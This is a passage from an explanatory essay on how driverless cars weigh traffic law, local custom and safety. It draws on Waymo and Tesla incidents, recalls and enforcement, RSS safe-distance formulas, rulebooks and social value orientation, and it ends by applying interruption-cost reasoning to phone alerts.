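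Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If so, the problem may have shrunk a good deal. But its cars could have passed buses illegally without being cited, because a citation requires a camera on the bus and an officer who reviews the footage. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added the incident of 25 March to its investigation. That incident is consistent with Waymo's statement, but it shows that violations continued for at least four months after the remedy.

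### Driving into closed lanes

Traffic cones also temporarily change the rules of a road. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during a ride through a construction zone that month, he could see signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

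Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In its filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, the company said the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses in vision-language models, which sometimes missed a norm and sometimes noticed it but weighed it badly against other considerations. The systems are very different, so the similarity may be superficial.

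Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the company's permits, barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stressed that nobody was injured and no car hit anything on Route 101. This is only partly reassuring for road workers, who rely on cars to stay out of the closure rather than steer round them.

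### Blocking the road by obeying

A car can also cause trouble by following the rules. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a Google car got stuck at a four-way stop during a test in 2009. Drivers at such a junction are supposed to stop and then leave in the order in which they arrived. The law requires a full stop, but many drivers skip it, and the drivers at this junction kept inching forward to settle who would go next. The Google car waited for them to stop completely, so it never took its turn.

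In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, pulled over a Google driverless car because traffic was building up behind it. The car was going 24 miles per hour in a 35 mph zone. The officer talked to the people on board about obstructing traffic but didn't write a ticket, because the car had broken no law.

Excessive caution does more damage when a whole fleet shares it, because the cars can hold up many junctions at once, while a hesitant human driver holds up only one. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once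 that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

CBS News also mentions that Waymo cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. During big events and power cuts, drivers usually abandon the ordinary routine, wave each other through and follow whoever seems to be in charge.

In 2023, San Francisco's fire department told state regulators that it had recorded more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. That January, firefighters had broken the window of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, to keep it from driving over their hoses. Human drivers clear a path for firefighters even if they have to mount a kerb or run a red light, so a car that stops where it is may be obeying the traffic code and still be in the way. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later in 2023, after one of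 its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

In August 2024, Waymo's empty cars kept waking people who lived beside a car park in central San Francisco by honking at one another at about four in the morning. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to sound the horn when another vehicle reversed towards them, to prevent low-speed collisions. This is good manners on a street, and Waymo said it had worked well there. The company had not foreseen how often its own cars would back towards each other while parking, and it changed the software.

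A person parking beside a colleague at four in the morning would know that the horn is for warning someone who hasn't noticed the car, and that the neighbours are asleep. The cars had a rule for using the horn but no information about its purpose. The neighbours were bystanders who were not in traffic at all.

### Misreading signals and failing to give them

On 6 November 2026, the day after the Burlingame incursion, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. They were using a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes ahead of the traffic so that nobody overtakes. A Waymo car passed the stopped traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars, at one point with its indicator on. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker.

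Police signal a traffic break by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on. Most drivers have rarely seen one, but they can guess what the weaving means, and the queue behind the police car confirms the guess. The Waymo car apparently treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, and using its indicator did not help.

Ordinary traffic depends on subtle signals. In 2015 a cyclist in Austin described meeting a Google car at a four-way stop. The car had reached the stop line just before him and had the right of way, so he waited for it to go. He was doing a track stand, balancing on his stationary bicycle by rocking it slightly back and forth. Each time the car began to move, he rocked forward about an inch, and it braked. This went on for about two minutes. A person would have looked at his face or noticed that he wasn't going anywhere, but the car seems to have treated each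 wobble as a sign that he was setting off.

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, studied such encounters in publicly posted videos of Waymo cars and of Teslas using "Full Self-Driving", a system that a human driver has to supervise. They concentrated on yielding because it takes two road users. One slows down or stops to offer the other the right of way, and the other has to recognise the offer and accept it by going.

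In some videos, the car did not yield when another road user could reasonably have expected it to. In others, somebody yielded to the car and it didn't go. The second mistake is awkward for the other person, who has stopped to let the car through and now has to guess whether it will stay put or set off late. If she sets off at the same moment as the car, both have to brake and start again.

This happens partly because drivers brake both to keep their distance and to tell somebody to go ahead. If a car's software treats slowing down purely as a way to avoid a collision, the car will send signals unintentionally and miss signals from others. Brown and colleagues suggest that designers could use a car's movement to communicate, for example in how early and how firmly it slows down.

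The videos can't show how common these failures are, because people are more likely to post a ride in which something odd happens. The software has also changed since they were recorded. But close analysis of video can show, second by second, how an exchange went wrong, which a crash database cannot do.

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car seemed to be driving itself, and watched how people crossed in front of it. Most crossed much as usual. Pedestrians had trouble mainly when the car moved forward just as they were about to step out. This suggests that people can do without eye contact as long as the car's movement makes sense to them, which is another reason for designers to treat movement as a signal.

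### Safer than people, and still breaking norms

None of the school-bus violations caused a collision, and Waymo's crash record is better than that of human drivers. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, 82% fewer that injured a cyclist, and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury. The researchers work for Waymo, but the paper was peer-reviewed and the company publishes its crash data. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

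This is a large benefit to bystanders. A city that had to choose between these cars and average human drivers should give it far more weight than a few dozen violations at bus stops. But it does not establish whether the cars follow the norms of the road, for several reasons.

A crash rate averages all the miles a car drives, and most of those miles contain no school bus, cones or traffic break. A car could get every one of these situations wrong and still have a low crash rate. The peer-reviewed figures also end before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025, so they don't cover the behaviour that led to California's ban.

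People also make allowances for the cars. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district told its bus drivers to be especially careful when they saw a Waymo near a stop. If a bus driver keeps the door shut until the car has gone, no child gets hurt and no crash is recorded, but only because the bus driver has taken on some of the car's responsibility.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA wants to know how the car is meant to behave near a school when children are arriving. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Many drivers would have slowed down before seeing anyone in danger, because people expect that outside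 a school in the morning, and Waymo's comparison of braking doesn't account for it.

Waymo's violations are hard to compare with those of human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 school-bus citations by mid-January, 24 of them to Waymo. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of those cited in the autumn term were not caught a second time. He meant that people learn from a ticket and Waymo had not. However, Waymo owns a fleet, so it would collect repeat citations even if each of its cars drove as well as a typical resident. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many encounters its cars had. Waymo says publicly only that they handle thousands a week and that it is confident they do better than people.

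### Who gets the ticket?

When a driverless car illegally passes a school bus in Austin, the penalty goes to the car's registered owner. The notices are therefore addressed to Waymo LLC, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Bot Mutiny reports that the tickets cost $300 each, so 24 of them come to $7,200, a small sum for a company that provides over half a million rides a week.

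The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, as CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district could send letters and tickets, but like any bystander, it could not change the cars' settings.

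Federal law does little about individual traffic violations because it regulates vehicles and leaves drivers' conduct to the states. NHTSA can order recalls and fine a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, for failing to answer its questions, but it cannot ticket a car for illegally passing a bus.

Police in California could give a parking ticket to an empty car, but a ticket for a moving violation needed a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them at a checkpoint for drunk drivers. They had nobody to cite, so they told the company about the mistake.

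A state law passed in 2024 closed this gap from 1 July 2026. When a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, an officer can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company responsible for it, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. The law attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV can use a pattern of notices as grounds to restrict a company's permit. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 also let it limit a fleet without withdrawing the whole permit, for example by excluding the fleet from certain roads.

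The freeway ban of November 2026 shows that restricting a company can achieve much more than a ticket. Waymo complied in California and also suspended its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban lasts until Waymo proves it has corrected the problem. Taking away a human driver's licence improves the behaviour of one car at most, whereas a restriction like this gives a company a reason to improve every car it runs.

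All these penalties are for breaking the law. An officer can't issue a notice when a driverless car never lets anyone merge, or ignores a driver who has stopped to let it through, because neither is an offence. People enforce such customs with horns, gestures and glares, which embarrass nobody if the car is empty.

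## How does a driverless car choose between law, custom and safety?

A driverless car cannot always obey the law and drive like everyone else. Speed limits are the most common example. Waymo (2023) analysed ten days of traffic in San Francisco and Phoenix and observed that vehicles exceeded the speed limit up to 47% of the time. An opinion piece in Streetsblog California (2025) blames lenient enforcement. It argues that drivers know they are unlikely to get a ticket unless they exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour, so they have come to see 10 over as normal and get annoyed with anyone who goes slower. If that is right, speeding meets Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm, because enough drivers do it and demand it of each other, even though it is illegal.

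Drivers also roll through stop signs and follow one another closely. A driverless car would break the law if it did all this, but it would delay other people if it did none of it, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do. Researchers have proposed a formula for how much room a car must leave, a ranking of the rules it may have to break, and a number for how much weight it should give to other people's convenience.

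### A minimum safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms, which are vague and change over time, so the paper offers a precise version based on five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. She should be careful where she can't see far, and avoid any accident she can avoid without causing another.

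To express the rule about hitting people from behind in mathematics, they imagine one car following another in a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that moment, then brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

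or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The most the rear car might accelerate during that time is a, and the least it will brake afterwards is b_min. The hardest braking it expects from the front car is b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

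| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Extra distance if it is accelerating | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1 |
| Its braking distance from 22 m/s | 22² ÷ (2 × 4) | 60.5 |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25 |
| Minimum gap | | 56.5 |

At this speed, 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds. People leave much less. Driving instructors commonly recommend two seconds, and a busy freeway lane can carry more than 2,000 cars an hour, which leaves less than 1.8 seconds per car, including the time the car itself takes to pass. If every car were five metres long and kept a 56.5-metre gap, the lane would carry only about 1,170 an hour. Human drivers would also keep moving into gaps this large, and the driverless car would have to drop back each time.

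Most of the 56.5 metres comes from assuming that the front car might brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If the rear car assumed the front car could stop dead, it would need 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a robotic car usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the minimum gap is 22 metres, or 1.1 seconds, which wouldn't seem overcautious on any freeway. But the car would then have to brake that hard whenever the gap became too small, which is unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous if a human driver is following closely.

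The formula shows how much room each assumption requires, but not which assumptions are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these determine what road users may expect of each other.

If the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by hand, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses proof-checking software to confirm it for a formal model of RSS. The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than b_max or if the rear car's sensors mismeasure the gap.

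RSS deliberately leaves room for assertive driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver never affects anyone else, because a car that changed lanes only when nobody had to slow down would block traffic in most societies. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) therefore interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving. The difference between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

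### Deciding which rule to break

Keeping a safe distance doesn't tell a car whether it may cross a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such choices that was used at nuTonomy, a driverless car developer. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule gives an outcome a score of 0 if it complies fully and a higher score the worse the violation. The score for a speed limit might be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its greatest excess speed, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly and as little as possible.

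Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules, so the ranking is a *partial order*. Censi and colleagues call it a "pre-order", which also allows ties. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Suppose a parked lorry blocks most of a lane bordered by a solid line. Censi and colleagues consider four paths in a simplified version of this problem.

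| Path | Leaves the car stuck | Crosses the line | Goes too near the lorry | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the lorry | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes | short |
| C: cross the line | no | yes | no | long |
| D: cross it by a longer route | no | yes | no | longest |

The top rule in their rulebook is to avoid getting stuck, and the bottom rule is to take a short path. Between them are two rules that aren't ranked against each other, keeping in lane and keeping clear of the lorry. Path B ranks above A because it is equally good on both middle rules and doesn't leave the car stuck. C and D also rank above A, because getting stuck is worse than crossing the line, and C ranks above D because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank B against C, so a designer has to decide whether the line or the clearance matters more. When the researchers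 tried both orders in planning experiments for their research car, it stayed in the lane under one and crossed the line under the other.

If the lorry leaves no room for B, the car crosses the line under either order. If its designer had ranked obeying the line above making progress, the car would wait for the lorry to leave. Waymo's school-bus recall involved a similar mistake, because the software ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped.

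The numerical penalties that Malle and colleagues proposed could let many small breaches outweigh a serious one. A strict ranking avoids this, because no number of breaches of a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one. But it also means that the slightest improvement on a higher rule justifies any breach of a lower one. If keeping clearance ranks above not crossing the line, the car will cross the line to gain the last few centimetres of clearance. Designers can soften this effect by giving two rules the same rank and combining their scores in a weighted sum.

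Ranking also allows a company to protect itself. Censi and colleagues suggest ranking collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those that others cause. In one experiment, the planning software's data showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was doing 9.5 metres per second and needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane. That choice is defensible, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, but it led to a harder crash in order to keep the car from being at fault.

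Censi and colleagues think it "should not be up to engineers" to choose priorities concerning safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set these priorities after public debate. At the time, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals.

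Ranking rules well doesn't help a car that fails to recognise when one applies. A police officer's directions at a junction override the traffic light, and few drivers would dispute this. But Waymo recalled its cars on 20 November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

### How much should a car care about other drivers?

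Many everyday choices break no rule either way, such as whether to let somebody in. For these, researchers have borrowed *social value orientation* from psychology. It is an angle, φ, that describes how much a person values other people's welfare relative to her own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

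U_self is the benefit to the driver and U_other is the benefit to the other road user. A driver with an angle of 0° cares only about herself, one at 45° cares equally about both, and one at 90° cares only about the other person.

Suppose a driver loses 2 points of convenience by letting another car merge, and the other driver gains 3. At 0° she counts only her own loss, so the total is −2 and she closes the gap. At 45° she gives both drivers equal weight, so the total is 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 3, or about 0.7, and she lets the other car in. With these invented numbers, she starts to yield at about 34°.

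Wilko Schwarting and colleagues applied this to driverless cars in 2019. Their program estimates another driver's angle from how she moves and uses it to predict what she will do next. For example, if she speeds up when a car signals to merge in front of her, the program infers a small angle and predicts that she won't yield. It models the encounter as a game in which each driver chooses the best response to the other. Schwarting and colleagues reported that including the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

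*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) accepts that the 2019 work explained and reproduced human driving better by including social preferences, but objects that the formula has to assign every benefit to one side or the other, even though avoiding a crash benefits both drivers. *Interaction-aware Decision-making* adds that solving the game takes long, complex computations, a drawback when a merge lasts a few seconds.

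Predicting people well doesn't determine which angle the car itself should have. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) holds that the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between 0° and 90°. The most altruistic car, at 90°, would let in everyone who wanted to merge and keep the people behind it waiting.

The formula also doesn't account for who deserves to go first. A driver who races past the queue and pushes in gains just as much from being let in as one who has waited her turn. Taking turns is a norm because drivers treat these two people differently, so queue-jumpers could easily exploit a car that only added up benefits.

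### Will pedestrians take advantage?

Adam Millard-Ball predicted in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians would exploit cars that always yield. He says a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing are playing chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but a collision is worst for both. Pedestrians often wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

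Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing at once gains a pedestrian 1 point and being hit loses her 1,000. She should cross only if the chance that the car won't stop is less than about 1 in 1,000. With human drivers, she can seldom be that sure. If she knows that a driverless car always stops, she should step out every time. Millard-Ball thought this could be good for cities, because pedestrians would have the streets to themselves more often. But the cars would be slow in busy areas, so fewer people might want to use them.

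The evidence for this is mixed. People in San Francisco have found that they can disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet (SFist, 2025). This exploits the car's caution, but as a prank or protest rather than a way to cross the road sooner. Pedestrians in the *Ghost Driver* experiment mostly behaved as usual, but they had met the car only once, which is not enough to learn that a car always gives way.

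Millard-Ball's game also leaves out norms between pedestrians and drivers. Many people would feel rude if they made a car brake for no good reason. They might feel less rude if the car were empty.

Designers can reduce the incentive by making cars yield less often when they don't have to. *Interaction-aware Decision-making* does this for a car that meets pedestrians by choosing angles between 0° and 90°, so that the car yields when necessary to avoid danger but still gives some weight to its own progress. Without threatening anyone, a car can go first when it has the right of way and the pedestrian is still on the pavement, and stop for anyone in the road.

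### What a car learns by copying people

The obvious way to make driverless cars follow customs is to train them on recordings of human drivers. The cars will then pick up bad habits along with good ones, because recordings show only what people do. A car trained this way on the streets that Waymo studied would have learned to speed.

Tesla once programmed its cars to follow custom instead of the law. In early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only if the speed limit on every approach was 30 mph or lower and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive this way and seldom get a ticket. Tesla knew of no crashes, but agreed to remove the feature after meeting NHTSA officials. Unlike a driver who rolls through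 a stop sign, a company that writes this custom into software creates a record of its intention to break the law.

Tesla had programmed the rolling stop as an option. Since 2024 its software has instead relied on a neural network trained on video of driving, so a car may break a law without anyone explicitly deciding that it should. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the reports, a car drove into a junction against a red light and then crashed (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA has asked Tesla about other violations, including driving in the wrong direction and ignoring signals at railway crossings.

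Only some of these violations look like imitation. Human drivers often speed and roll through stop signs, so a car that does these things may have learned them from people. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions recent tests in which FSD often sped and passed cyclists illegally, as human drivers also do. But few people drive into a junction when the light has been red for some time, or drive on the wrong side of the road. Those violations are at least as likely to come from a mistake in perception or planning as from imitation.

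The cars in NHTSA's investigation also had a human driver. The software requires the driver to pay full attention, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opens Tesla Probe After Crashes Involving FSD*, although many drivers told regulators that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do. The reports show what the software attempted and what the driver failed to prevent, not how a driverless car would behave. The same is true of a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver assistance was on (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*).

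A year after the investigation opened, no resulting recall had been reported. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed the investigation among the agency's actions on Tesla and gave no outcome. NHTSA did upgrade a different investigation, into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, such an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem.

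More recently, on 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones while their automated system is driving. The petitioner supplied three videos. The agency counts four incidents, none of them a crash, and puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. It has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Driving 10 over the limit may be customary on a freeway, but many drivers who do it there would condemn it outside a school. A car that learned a general habit of speeding would not make that distinction.

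### Waymo's more assertive cars

In 2025 Waymo deliberately made its cars less polite, after years of building cars that were more polite than human drivers. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the San Francisco Chronicle that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", because the car then does what people expect of other drivers. SFist reports, for example, that the cars began to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crossing. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules.

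In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He argued that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without making them more assertive. His main example, which resembles the parked lorry, is a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A human driver would cross the line, and Waymo's cars now do too.

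One of Bindley's interviewees, Jennifer Jeffries, once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as Uber drivers.

People outside the cars had more complaints. Marc Schreiber was startled when a Waymo he was crossing in front of began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its bonnet. Bindley describes another Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A third interviewee had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop fully, and Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents.

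Schreiber's experience is a problem for the claim that assertive cars are more predictable. He knew how Waymos used to behave, but no one told him that a software update had changed their behaviour. People who share the streets with a fleet learn how its cars drive, so even a change towards normal human driving can surprise them for a while.

There is a good case for crossing the line to pass a delivery truck, because everyone behind the car benefits and nobody is worse off if the opposite lane is clear. The case for moving off the moment a pedestrian is out of the way is much weaker, because it saves the passenger only a second or so and frightens a bystander. Both are customary, so a company cannot justify a manoeuvre just by showing that people do it.

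It also matters who accepts the custom. Taxi drivers often stop in bicycle lanes to drop people off. Hoodline (2026) reports that Waymos do this too, sometimes for minutes, forcing cyclists and scooter riders to swerve into traffic. Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who photographed it. Drivers may accept the practice, but the cyclists who share the road with them don't.

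Critics say assertive driving puts Waymo's best argument, its safety record, at risk. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre for a company with such a good record. So far the company's crash figures do not support this fear. Bindley cites Waymo's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, made when the fleet had driven about 100 million miles. Waymo now claims 95% fewer, based on more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Most of those miles came after the change, so a large rise in serious crashes would probably have shown up. But these are Waymo's own figures, and they don't include pedestrians who were frightened but not hit.

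The change hasn't stopped the cars from hesitating, either. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), published a year later, a reader describes cars that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, it said its cars would obey the speed limit except in rare situations. Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, pointed out that they might therefore drive significantly slower than surrounding traffic. In *Waymo's Highway Launch*, Road to Autonomy asks whether a car that sticks to 65 mph is really safer when everyone else is doing 70 to 75. It cites the Solomon curve, a finding from the 1960s that drivers who went much faster or slower than the traffic around them crashed more often. That research covered rural highways, where some of the slow cars may have been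 turning, so it is a poor guide to modern freeways.

Driverless cars that obey the speed limit might also change the custom of speeding. If drivers speed partly because everyone else does, enough law-abiding cars could weaken that expectation. In heavy traffic, they would slow the drivers behind them even if the custom stayed the same. Streetsblog California welcomes this prospect. Changing the custom would take many such cars, however, and in the meantime they would infuriate the drivers behind them.

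### Moving to a new city

Customs differ from place to place, so driving that is normal in one may be rude or timid in another. Censi and colleagues write that nuTonomy, which had offices in Boston and Singapore, planned to start from a base rulebook valid everywhere, then add local priorities and local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Engineers have to add a new rule below all the existing ones to be sure of preserving every priority already in the rulebook. A local custom added there can guide the car only where the other rules leave it a choice.

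The car can also learn some quantities from local drivers, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. Censi and colleagues argue that this cannot compromise safety, even if someone feeds the car misleading data, because the safety rules still take priority. That may be true of collisions, but if drivers in some city habitually pass cyclists with half a metre to spare, a car that learned its clearance there would do so too. Cyclists would hate this even if it never hit anyone. A designer could prevent it by setting a fixed minimum clearance for cyclists, but would have to notice the problem first.

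A driverless car should anticipate some local customs without following them. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. A driverless car in Boston that made this turn would be taking the right of way from oncoming drivers. But a car not designed to anticipate the turn would risk hitting someone turning across its path when it drove straight on at a green light.

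## How should a phone or voice assistant decide when to speak and what to say aloud?

A phone has to decide dozens of times a day whether to interrupt, though a badly timed ring does far less harm than a car turning across traffic at the wrong moment. Each time, it also has to decide what form the interruption should take (a ring, a vibration, a whisper or a text on the screen) and how much it may say in front of whoever is there. It can get one of these decisions right and another wrong. For example, an assistant might wait for a pause in the dinner conversation, then embarrass its owner by reading out a message from the bank.

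*Interruptibility* is how acceptable it is to interrupt a person at a given moment. Engineers have tried to estimate it since before smartphones existed, but for most of that time they have considered only the phone's owner.

### When is an interruption worth it?

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a Microsoft Research paper that first appeared in 1999, proposed that a computer should alert its user when the value of telling her now exceeds the cost of interrupting her:

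$$\text{net value of an alert} = \text{value of telling her now} - \text{cost of interrupting her}$$

People check their messages sooner or later anyway, so an alert is worth only the time it saves. Its value is therefore the delay before the user would have looked, multiplied by the cost of each minute's delay. Since the computer doesn't know how urgent the message is, it averages over the possible levels of urgency H, using the probability of each:

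$$\text{value} = \text{expected delay} \times \sum_j p(H_j)\,C_d(H_j)$$

The cost of an alert depends on its form, A, and on what the user is concentrating on, F. The computer is uncertain about this too, so it averages again:

$$\text{cost}(A) = \sum_j p(F_j)\,C(A, F_j)$$

To estimate F, Horvitz and colleagues combined evidence such as the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, and keyboard and mouse activity. Their model distinguished states such as listening to a presentation, casual conversation and private time. Their Priorities system applied the method to email, using a program trained to estimate each message's urgency. The method also lets a computer hold several messages and announce them together, which distracts the user only once.

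The library call shows how the rule works, using invented numbers. The call has an 80% chance of being ordinary, in which case each minute of delay in telling the owner loses 0.1 points, and a 20% chance of being urgent, in which case each minute loses 0.6. The average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 points per minute. She would otherwise look at her phone in 30 minutes, so telling her now is worth 6 points. She always notices a ring but notices a vibration only 80% of the time, so vibrating is worth 4.8.

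She is equally likely to be concentrating hard or browsing. A ring takes away 2 points if she is concentrating and 1 if she is browsing, or 1.5 on average. A vibration takes away 1.4 if she is concentrating and 0.6 if she is browsing, or 1 on average.

This calculation leaves out bystanders, because the rule counts only the user's losses. Suppose 25 other readers would hear a ring and lose 0.2 points each, while two neighbours would hear a vibration and lose 0.1 points each.

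| | Ring | Vibrate | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of telling the owner now | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Cost to the owner | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Net value for the owner alone** | **4.5** | **3.8** | **0** |
| Cost to the other readers | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Net value for everyone** | **−0.5** | **3.6** | **0** |

If only the owner mattered, the phone should ring. When the other readers are also considered, ringing is worse than staying silent, and the phone should vibrate. It should vibrate even if it gives the readers' annoyance only 15% of the weight it gives its owner's.

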